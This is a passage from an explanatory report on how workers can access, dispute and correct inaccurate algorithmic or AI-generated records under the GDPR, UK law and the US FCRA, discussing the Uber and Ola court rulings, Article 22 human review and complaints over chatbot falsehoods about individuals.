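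The results confirmed Uber's statement that its average share of the fare had stayed at about 25%, but they also supported the drivers who distrusted the company. Uber's median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. The average stayed level because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Among the 114 drivers with data for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

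The drivers had volunteered and may have had more problems with Uber than most. The study could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from that of other changes, such as demand or the number of drivers, and it did not look for false entries about individuals. Its most useful finding for a driver disputing one cancelled trip may be the missing trip identifier, because even a complete set of files may not show which payment belongs to which journey.

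Some workers say they don't get even that much. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces the privacy organisation's five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, which operates Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to train AI systems. noyb filed the complaints on 27 October 2026. They allege unanswered data requests, third-party tracking and repeated identity checks, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. That may address the complaint about tracking, but it doesn't address the one about data requests, because people who consent to the collection of their data keep the right to see it.

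### Whether access to evidence wins cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes five ways an attempt to contest an algorithmic decision can fail. Each of these failures can happen to a worker with a false record.

| Type of failure | Example at work |
|---|---|
| Opacity | A driver learns only of a "policy violation" |
| Explanation without evidence | The picker hears about 34 idle minutes but can't see the scans |
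| Evidence without a forum | A courier has proof of a closed bridge but nowhere to send it |
| A forum without standards | A manager accepts an explanation one day and rejects the same one the next |
| Standards without remedies | The employer admits the mistake but leaves the 34 minutes on file |

Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have focused on opacity and neglected the other four. To support this, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering employment, housing, credit, healthcare, policing, state benefits and online platforms. In the 120 resolved cases, people with full or partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those without it in 1 of 11 (9%).

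Detailed explanations seemed to make little difference. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether they had received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. The four people who received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence all lost.

Access would probably help a typical worker much less than the gap between 93% and 9% suggests. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may lead to both access and victory. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and does not claim that access causes success.

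The coding adds to the problem. One person coded every case, and when it was unclear whether plaintiffs had access, Stewart counted them as having it if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This makes the result partly circular, because plaintiffs with specific claims would be more likely to win anyway. The main results also include 10 failed cases without access, while the appendix lists 13. Using the appendix would lower the success rate without access from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14, so the broad pattern would hold.

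Three of the claims that failed without access came from Uber and Lyft drivers. Courts sent these claims to arbitration or otherwise blocked them on arbitration grounds. Better evidence would not have helped the drivers get into court, because they lacked what Stewart calls a forum.

Workers may also gain very little from cases counted as successes in this data. Stewart counts the Dutch lawsuits over Uber's and Ola's data as successes because the drivers obtained favourable rulings. But Dubal reported in January 2025, almost two years after the drivers won on appeal, that Uber still hadn't given them adequate information and had paid them penalties instead.

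Stewart proposes a right to test the software. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a copy of it and could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would have to justify the difference. Such tests could expose a biased model, but they would help the picker less. If the picker changed the 34 idle minutes to zero, the warning would disappear, which would prove that the entry caused the warning but not that the entry was false.

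### The dispute over how much data access helps

In the Yale Law Journal, Dubal argues that European data laws wrongly treat workers like consumers, who can read about a company's practices and go elsewhere. Workers depend on their wages and must follow their employer's instructions, so many won't risk annoying the employer with a request. Those who do ask often need a union or a charity to help them understand the reply.

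Dubal's second argument is that knowing a rule may help workers little under newer software. Workers could learn and follow the rules of older management systems, but newer systems may compare workers with one another and adjust constantly. Dubal cites leaked documents indicating that Amazon's systems marked warehouse workers for dismissal when their productivity fell into the bottom quarter. If everyone there worked 10% faster, a quarter of them would still be in the bottom quarter. Farrar, who has spent years obtaining such data, told Dubal: "We understand the logic and then the rule changes."

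The Uber and Ola cases are Dubal's main evidence. The drivers won in court, but this did little to stop suspensions and dismissals they considered arbitrary, and they still received unequal and unpredictable pay for the same work. Dubal concludes that laws should ban harmful practices, such as letting software set wages or dismiss people, and that where transparency rules remain, companies should have to disclose data without waiting for a request, in a form computers can analyse.

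Pedrazzi is more hopeful about data rights if workers use them together. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can obtain certain data in a reusable format and pass it on. Pedrazzi suggests that food couriers could form a cooperative, pool their data and audit how a platform pays them or allocates orders. The Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, could give such cooperatives official recognition. Pedrazzi concedes that it is unclear how that law applies to work, that pooling may conflict with the GDPR's limits on collecting data, and that many worker organisations lack the technology.

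The Uber pay study is close to what Pedrazzi has in mind, and it supports parts of both arguments. Binns and colleagues found a pattern in the pooled data that no driver could have found alone. But they spent two years on the project and concluded it would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's sustained efforts. Getting platforms to answer often took complaints to regulators and legal representation.

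Pooling their data could also help couriers prove a shared GPS fault without waiting for the platform to disclose it. They would need Article 15 as well as Article 20, because Article 20 covers data that people provide, including by using a service, but not what a company infers from it, such as a fraud score.

Dubal's argument about changing rules matters less for someone with a false record, because whether the picker was scanning items at 10:20 doesn't depend on how the employer's software works today. Worker Info Exchange has helped some people get their jobs back, which fits this. Dubal's argument about fear and cost still applies in full, since a picker who is afraid to send a request will never see the scans. Dubal also accepts that data can help workers organise and can show how closely a company controls them, which strengthens their claim to be employees.

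### The plan to limit access requests

Access requests may soon become easier to refuse. Pending GDPR amendments in the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package would let an organisation reject an access request as excessive, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe the request was excessive. Under the Commission's explanatory text, very broad requests should also count as excessive.

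The Commission wants to stop people from misusing requests, for example by provoking a refusal and then demanding compensation. Employers have a legitimate complaint, because a dismissed manager who asks for every email that mentions them can create weeks of work. Most requests probably cost much less to answer. Stewart estimates that answering one costs €15 to €50, and that an organisation receives two to five a year for every thousand people whose data it holds. At those rates, an employer with a thousand workers would spend at most €250 a year.

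*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, examined how four past workplace cases would have gone under the proposed rules. The cases, including those against Uber and Ola, had ended in regulatory enforcement or successful claims. The researchers concluded that companies could have resisted the drivers' requests by arguing that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to see data their employer already has.

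The study is a legal prediction from an institute linked to trade unions, and courts might interpret the new wording more narrowly. One of the main purposes of the right of access is to let people check whether their data is accurate, so a picker who writes "I want to verify the idle time recorded on 4 October" should be safe even under the Commission's text. A worker who sends the same request after filing an unfair dismissal claim has a second purpose, supporting that claim, and the employer could point to it.

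The rule on broad requests could do more damage. The picker knows the date and the scanner, but Leila's dismissal letter gives her no such details, so she can only ask for all the records behind the phrase "serious safety failings". Her employer could call that request excessive, even though she can't narrow it until she has seen the file.

The study tested the Commission's wording, and the member states have since agreed on their own version in the Council. For workers, the most important point in the negotiations with the Parliament is whether the final text defines abuse by a person's purpose or by their bad faith. If the test is bad faith, and the employer has to prove that the worker meant to cause harm, a worker seeking evidence for a tribunal could still get it. Under a test of purpose, the employer could refuse the request because the worker wants the evidence for a lawsuit, and the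 worker might have to win a separate dispute over access first.

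## How a false record is corrected

Suppose a warehouse picker makes an access request and receives an entry reading "idle from 14:02 to 14:31", along with a scanner log proving that they were working at the time. The entry still counts against the picker until the employer changes it. Under the GDPR, the picker can demand a correction, stop most uses of the entry in the meantime, and have the employer pass the correction on to others who received the data.

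### A correction request, step by step

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if nobody complains. Article 5(2) also requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

Article 16 gives the picker a personal right to rectification, which means having inaccurate personal data corrected or incomplete data completed. Britain kept this right after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, explains how to use it. A request can be spoken or written, can go to anyone in the organisation and doesn't have to mention Article 16. A picker who tells a supervisor "that's wrong, I was scanning, please fix it" has made a valid request, though a written one is easier to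 prove. The deadlines are the same as for an access request. The employer must consider the picker's evidence and should check more thoroughly when the data is used for significant decisions.

The picker should use Article 18 in the same message. It lets people restrict the use of data they dispute as inaccurate while the organisation checks it. During the check, the employer may store the entry but generally may not use it without the picker's consent, so it shouldn't issue a warning over the disputed minutes. One of the exceptions is for protecting other people's rights, which a platform might invoke if a passenger has reported a driver as drunk. The ICO recommends restricting disputed data during a check even if nobody asks.

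Once the employer has corrected the entry, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The employer must also name the recipients if the worker asks.

The whole request can be short:

> My record for 4 October says I was idle from 14:02 to 14:31. I was picking with scanner 118, which had logged me out. The attached log shows 96 scans. Please delete the idle entry and recalculate every total that includes it. Please do not use the entry until you have checked this. Please also tell me who has received it.

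As with access requests, an employer that refuses must give its reasons and mention the right to complain. The ICO also considers it good practice for the employer to note on the system that the worker disputes the entry. If a worker repeats a request without new evidence, the employer may refuse it as manifestly unfounded or excessive, so the first request should include the best evidence. The guidance gives no figures on how many workers' requests succeed.

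### Accurate for what purpose?

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments are personal data and explained what makes personal data "inaccurate". Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court, applying the directive that preceded the GDPR, said that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose of collecting it. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew, and wrong answers do that, so a candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct them afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost part of one, or recorded a comment that did not reflect the examiner's evaluation.

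A warehouse picker can't have an accurate record of a slow hour removed just because it looks bad, but can object if the system credits their scans to a colleague or loses the data from half the shift.

A record's purpose can also support the employer's claim that it is accurate. "No scans linked to this login from 14:02 to 14:31" is accurate in a log for tracing scanner faults. An employer might say that "idle" means only that no scans were linked to the login, which would make the entry true by definition. The picker can reply that the employer uses the entry to judge effort, and that it is false for that purpose.

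A similar argument about definitions arose in Hungary. In *Deldits* (case C-247/23), decided in March 2025, the EU Court ruled that an authority keeping a public register must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity. Another claimant cited that judgment in seeking to change the "sex" entry in Hungary's personal data and address register, arguing that the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth". The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, refused the correction (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Whoever defines a field's purpose can therefore strongly influence whether its contents are judged to be wrong.

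*Deldits* also held that an organisation may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" of the inaccuracy, as far as it can reasonably require this from the person, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025). Hungary could not insist on proof of gender reassignment surgery. PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification* similarly advises that organisations may request proof but must not impose an unreasonable burden. Together with the employer's duty to demonstrate accuracy, this suggests that the worker should give a specific reason to doubt the entry and any evidence they can reasonably obtain, and the employer should check the logs that only it holds. The law is less clear about who loses the dispute if the logs no longer exist.

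### Four kinds of entry

| Entry | Inaccurate if | Who can prove it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Idle from 14:02 to 14:31" | The worker was working, or the entry misleads about why work stopped | Mostly the employer, from its logs | Deletion, or amendment of the reason |
| "Probable fraud" | The inputs or the calculation are wrong, or the probability is overstated | The platform for the calculation, the worker for the circumstances | Recalculation, or an amendment showing that a check cleared the worker |
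| "Poor attitude" | It rests on a false fact, or nobody held that opinion | The worker for the fact, the manager for the opinion | Correction of the fact; otherwise an added statement |
| "Leila forgot to send the client the safety notice" | It names the wrong person or leaves out something important | Whoever has the recording, plus witnesses | Amendment, sentence by sentence |

If a warehouse picker was scanning during a period logged as idle, the record is fabricated and the employer should delete it. If the conveyor had jammed, the length of the pause is correct, but the record is distorted. British law helps here because, as the ICO notes, it treats data as inaccurate when it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Under the GDPR, the picker can also argue that the entry is incomplete and ask the employer to add the reason for the pause. It is better for the employer to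 change the code from "idle" to "equipment stoppage" than to attach a comment, because software that adds up idle minutes will leave out the recoded pause but will probably still count one that only has a comment.

If an inference of "probable fraud" is based on a cancellation that never happened, the driver can dispute the cancellation like any other fact. The harder case is an innocent driver whose data and score are both correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a score of 0.83, about 83 of every 100 drivers with that score have committed fraud. The other 17 or so are honest, even though 0.83 is the correct score for them too.

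In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, the EU's data protection authorities gave the comparable example of a patient whom a surgery's software places in a group likely to get heart disease. They said that this profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, but the patient may add a statement, for example one based on a more detailed examination. A driver could likewise add a statement supported by a garage bill that explains the cancelled trips.

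The driver can also challenge the word "probable". In the earlier selfie-check example, only 49% of the flagged couriers were impostors, so a file that called each of them a "probable impostor" would overstate the platform's evidence. A score good enough for choosing which accounts to inspect may be much too weak to be recorded as the reason for a deactivation.

After an inspection clears the driver, the platform may want to keep the flag as a true record that its software raised an alarm. The ICO accepts similar records in other settings. It expects a medical record to keep a mistaken diagnosis alongside the correct one, since the patient did receive that diagnosis. Its guidance for police says they can keep accurate records of allegations even if the allegations are unfounded. A delivery app has a weaker case for keeping such records than a hospital or a police force. In *Nowak*, the Court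 also said a person may be able to have data erased once it has served its purpose. If the platform does keep the flag, it should read "flagged 3 May, checked and cleared 10 May", and the software should no longer count it towards a suspension.

Workers have the least power over opinions, such as "poor attitude". In Ireland, an organisation must correct data only if it is factually inaccurate, according to the Data Protection Commission's *What can I do if I find that personal data held about*. It doesn't have to change or erase an opinion just because the person disagrees with it, but it can add that person's statement. The ICO takes much the same view, provided the record makes clear that it contains an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is.

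That proviso matters when a chatbot drafts the review. If the chatbot writes that an employee has a poor attitude and the manager never thought so, the sentence records nobody's evaluation, and it resembles the comment in *Nowak* that misstates the examiner's view. The employee could ask the manager whether they hold that opinion, but the manager can say yes and adopt the sentence after the fact. The employee then has to dispute the facts behind it. For example, "Poor attitude: refused three shifts" is open to correction if the employee refused only one.

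Some public bodies already let people add a statement to a record they dispute. Cumbria Police call this a "disputed information marker" and help people write it. Gloucestershire County Council says in *Can my request be refused?* that it will add the person's view to the record so that both opinions are available for later decisions. This works when a person reads the file, but it does little if software has already turned "poor attitude" into a score of two out of five and uses only that score.

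Leila should contest each sentence of the AI-written meeting note separately. The misattribution is like the mixed-up exam scripts, and amending the name fixes it. The note should also mention the prompt fix, though this second correction now matters to Tom. The employer might respond that the note accurately preserves what the transcription software produced. At most, that would justify keeping the original with a clear correction, but not relying on it.

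Leila may want the false note kept, because if she challenges her dismissal, it is her best evidence of where the accusation came from. She can ask the employer to restrict access to the original under Article 18, so that nobody uses it against her, and to put a corrected version in the working file.

### Where the error survives

Correcting the first entry often leaves its effects in place. Suppose the picker's employer pays a €50 bonus for any week with fewer than 60 idle minutes. The false entry brings one week's total to 78 minutes, when it should have been 49. Three weeks later, the employer deletes the 29 minutes from the log. By then:

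- A separate table still shows the weekly total of 78, because the software calculated it once, at the end of that week.
- The picker hasn't received the €50.
- A monthly ranking has placed the picker near the bottom.
- A chatbot has written "frequently idle in the afternoons" in a draft review.
- The temp agency that supplied the picker has a copy of the ranking.

Article 19 covers the agency but probably not the supervisor who saved the table in a private spreadsheet, because the EU Court held in the case about the Finnish bank that employees acting on an organisation's instructions are not recipients. The ICO interprets the British term more broadly in its guidance. The spreadsheet, the total and the ranking each still fall under Articles 5 and 16 as inaccurate personal data, so the picker should name them in the request rather than rely on the employer to look for them.

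The draft review is harder to correct, since the employer may call it an opinion. Under Britain's Data Protection Act, as published by Better Regulation, if the regulator orders an organisation to correct inaccurate data, it may also order the organisation to correct or erase opinions that appear to be based on that data. This power would cover Leila's review and perhaps her dismissal letter, but only if the regulator decides to issue an enforcement notice.

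An error can also start in a score. In 2022, a coding error at the American credit bureau Equifax made consumers' credit scores wrong for three weeks, some by 20 points or more, according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss*. The consumers who sued said that lenders had refused them credit, charged them more or required a co-signer. Fixing the code did not reverse the refusals lenders had already made. Four years after the error, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

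A complete correction of the picker's record would require the employer to:

1. Correct the entry, or lock it if someone needs it as evidence.
2. Recalculate every total, score and ranking that used it.
3. Find and amend the texts that repeat it, including AI-written summaries.
4. Notify outside recipients and replace internal copies.
5. Reconsider the decisions it influenced, and pay the €50.
6. Repair the cause, so that scanner 118 doesn't do the same to the next picker.

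Rectification clearly covers the first three steps where the data is inaccurate, and Article 19 covers part of the fourth. Rectification does not by itself reverse a warning or a dismissal. The employer also has to know where the entry went, so its systems must record the sources of each score and summary. A correction will automatically update a total in a linked spreadsheet, but not a sentence that someone pasted into an email.

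Rankings complicate correction further because they are relative. If the recalculation lifts the picker out of the bottom quarter, a colleague drops into it. The employer may then be reluctant to reopen a ranking it has already acted on, though that is hardly a reason to penalize the picker for a faulty scanner.

### Complaints about what chatbots write

The best-known attempts to correct AI-generated falsehoods have involved ChatGPT, and by late 2026 they had produced few results in Europe. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT got a person's date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The complaint started in Austria and moved to the Irish regulator, where it was still pending in December 2025, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows.

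The second complaint arose after ChatGPT told a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland took over this case as well, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story much earlier. According to heise online, noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web, and nobody had established that OpenAI had corrected the model itself.

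In May 2026, four Canadian privacy offices published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had since retired. All four found that the company had not given people an adequate way to correct their data, and three found that it had breached accuracy rules, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). When OpenAI could not correct a false statement, it put the person's verified details on a "blocklist" that kept them out of answers. The blocklist did not fully cover people whose identity OpenAI could not match to the data, for instance because they had a common name. OpenAI told the investigators that removing particular facts from a trained model was "not currently feasible".

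OpenAI disputed most of the findings but made changes. When someone requests a correction, the company can now prompt the model to search the web for current information about that person. It can also block a single detail about a public figure instead of everything about them. The federal office considered the matter conditionally resolved. The overview doesn't report how many people got a false statement corrected.

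Employers will find it hard to use OpenAI's technical defence, because Leila's note is a stored document with her name on it, and changing a sentence takes a minute. The false sentence is also almost certainly personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual, and a statement in a personnel file is meant to be taken as fact.

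The defence becomes more relevant when an employer trains a model on staff documents, as Meta's employees allege Meta did. In an access complaint that Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed in 2025, OpenAI explained that it had no index linking its training data to individuals. It could search for an email address but could not find every passage about a person (*Record of Amicable Resolution*, 2025). If an employer's assistant was trained on Leila's note, it could repeat the old version even after the employer corrected the note.

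It is safer for the assistant to look up personnel documents each time someone asks a question, because it will then usually find the corrected note. Web search helped in roughly the same way in Holmen's case. Blocking answers about Leila would be a poor substitute, since the false note would remain in the file for the next HR officer to read. Even with a good lookup system, a manager may ask whether there are "any concerns about Leila", read a false answer and close the window. If the system doesn't save the exchange, Leila has no record to correct, although the manager now has a worse opinion of her.

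### The American dispute procedure

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 16, but it has had a detailed correction procedure for one type of record since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers consumer reports, which include the background checks that employers buy from outside firms. An employer that intends to reject or dismiss someone because of such a report must first give them a copy. The person can then dispute an entry with the reporting firm free of charge:

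1. The firm passes the dispute to whoever supplied the information, such as a court database or a former employer, within five business days.
2. It investigates within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more evidence along the way.
3. It deletes or corrects anything that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
4. If the dispute remains unresolved, the person can add a short statement to the file.
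5. On request, the firm sends the correction to employers that the person names and that received the report in the past two years.

The third step is more favourable to workers than the GDPR's wording, because it settles what happens when nobody can prove whether a record is accurate. If this rule applied to the picker, an employer that had deleted the raw logs would have to delete the record of the 29 idle minutes as well. The procedure also gives people a chance to respond before they lose the job. Its weak point is verification, because a supplier may compare the disputed entry with its own database, find that they match and confirm an error that came from that database.

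In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces much of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), said the Act applied to background dossiers and algorithmic scores used in hiring and other employment decisions. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In. The withdrawal didn't change the statute, and the CFPB still brings cases under it. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal court in California let the CFPB's amended claims against a credit reporting agency proceed, though that case is not about worker scores.

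Two job applicants took up this argument in January 2026, when they sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates applicants' "likelihood of success" from zero to five for large employers. They allege that these ratings are hidden consumer reports and that applicants had no opportunity to correct inaccuracies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The theory was still being tested in October, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

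A victory for the applicants could let workers dispute scores an employer buys from an outside firm, but it would help much less with records the employer makes itself. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the Act exempts information about a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person. Amazon's own scanners record a picker's idle minutes, so the picker probably couldn't use the Act to dispute them.

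## Human review inside the company

In human review, a person inside the organisation re-examines its own record or decision. When a picker asks the employer to delete 34 idle minutes and withdraw the warning, the outcome depends on who handles the request. A second supervisor might check the scanner's log and cancel both, or the supervisor who signed the warning might look at the same screen again. Both count as human review. European law sometimes requires more, mainly through Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

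### The elements of Article 22

In its SCHUFA ruling, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met.

There must be a decision. The Court reads "decision" broadly, so it covers a lockout from an app and can even cover the calculation of a score.

The rule applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a person's signature does not by itself take a decision outside it. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that a company cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the review to count as human involvement, the reviewer needs the authority and competence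 to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The decision must also have legal effects for the worker or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending a driver's contract has legal effects, and blocking the account cuts off the driver's income. A written warning is a less clear case, but it probably qualifies where national law makes a warning the formal step before dismissal. The entry "Idle, 34 min" almost certainly doesn't qualify by itself.

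If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Court called this a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break the rule even if no worker has objected. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Platforms usually prefer the contract exception and argue that they can't handle millions of trips without automatic fraud checks. Data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Consent is a weak basis at work, because a courier who must accept the checks or lose the job has little choice.

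The GDPR further restricts face checks. Biometric data that identifies someone is a special category of data, and a solely automated decision may rely on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A platform therefore can't rely on the contract exception alone if it locks out couriers after a failed face match without anyone looking at the photos.

When a company uses the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the worker obtain human intervention, state their view, and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same minimum. A courier who disputes a lockout can then insist that a person look at the selfie and read the courier's explanation.

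These rights apply only when software decided alone. If the supervisor was meaningfully involved in the picker's warning, Article 22 gives the picker no right to a second opinion. The picker can still ask for rectification of the 34 minutes, but would need employment law or a company procedure to get the warning reconsidered.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

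The Court rejected that division of labour. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise the person would lack protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

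The same gap can arise at work. Suppose a fraud-detection firm sells scores to delivery apps, and the apps close nearly every account that scores above 0.80. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the firm itself is probably making automated decisions about couriers. It would then need one of the exceptions, and a courier could ask it for the logic behind the score.

The outcome is less certain when an employer calculates the score itself and passes it to one of its own supervisors. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would help the worker, but the Court assumed three parties in its argument about the gap. An employer that holds both the score and the explanation can't send the worker back and forth in the same way.

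It is also hard to measure from outside how strongly someone relies on a score. If 97 of every 100 fraud flags are correct, a careful supervisor would confirm 97, but so could one who mostly rubber-stamps them. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the supervisor rejected the three false flags. Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, thinks the judgment has added to the confusion over what counts as solely automated.

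### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the management of drivers in three judgments. The drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), asked for information about how the companies' algorithms worked (Metikoš 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). One case concerned Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and another concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets fares and averages ratings. The third, against Ola, covered its fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

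The case about the four accounts depended on what Uber's staff had done. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and passed cases to two members of an operational risk team. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to look beyond the software's output for facts that confirmed or ruled out fraud. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account.

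Uber's review procedure is respectable on paper, and in 2021 the district court accepted it as human intervention (WageIndicator, *March 2021*). The drivers had not contested Uber's description of it at that stage (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

On appeal they did, and Uber could not show that its staff had followed the procedure in any meaningful way. For three of the drivers, Uber didn't explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act" (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court also had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding the case based on that conversation.

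The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview is an imperfect test of whether someone reviewed a case properly. A manager can hold one after deciding the outcome, and a careful reviewer might clear a driver from the GPS trace without calling anyone. But if the explanation lies outside the app, such as a closed bridge or a flat tyre, the reviewer is unlikely to discover it without asking the driver. The ruling also required the company to describe what its reviewers did, which is sensible because only the company has that information.

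The court ordered disclosure:

- Uber had to give the drivers whose deactivations were automated the personal data behind those decisions, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used.
- The companies had to explain the factors in their automated decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.
- Ola had to disclose how it used earning profiles and fraud scores in automated decisions, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.
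- Drivers were also entitled to see the internal profiles kept about them and the related performance tags, as TaxiPoint reports.

The drivers had asked for information, so winning gave them material to contest the accusation of fraud. It did not restore anyone's account, and the court did not decide whether the accusation was true.

Even the disclosure was hard to get. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the disclosure order in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. By then it owed them €584,000 in penalties, for 146 days at €4,000 a day, and the total was still rising. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says that Uber had supplied only further details of its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling,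 and had argued again that the decisions weren't automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. ADCU backed the drivers, so it isn't neutral, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by the EU's agency for working conditions, gives the same sums. According to Dubal, Uber still hadn't complied adequately in January 2025.

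The €825 million fine of August 2026 partly concerns a different stage of the process. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber's statement that people review permanent deactivations for fraud doesn't contradict the first finding, which covers only temporary ones. But the appeal court had examined permanent deactivations for fraud and found the review inadequate in three cases out of four. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

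### Newer rules on human review

The Amsterdam drivers had to show that software had decided alone. Some newer rules make that proof less important. However, the British reform and a proposed change to the GDPR would give employers more freedom to automate.

| Rule | What it requires of people in the company | What the worker can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account | An explanation, a contact person and a review, even if software only supported the decision |
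| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained people with authority must oversee high-risk systems | No right to a review |
| UK GDPR after the 2025 reform | Companies may usually automate significant decisions, with safeguards | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest, if the decision was solely automated |
| Article 22 as the Commission would amend it | The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision | The same three safeguards as now |

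Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those employees must be competent, trained and authorized to override the software. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing this job. Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally harmful decision. A platform that wants to suspend a driver at night over a report of drunk driving therefore needs somebody on duty to make that decision.

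Article 11 requires the platform to explain any decision that software made or supported, give written reasons for a suspension, and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks of the request.

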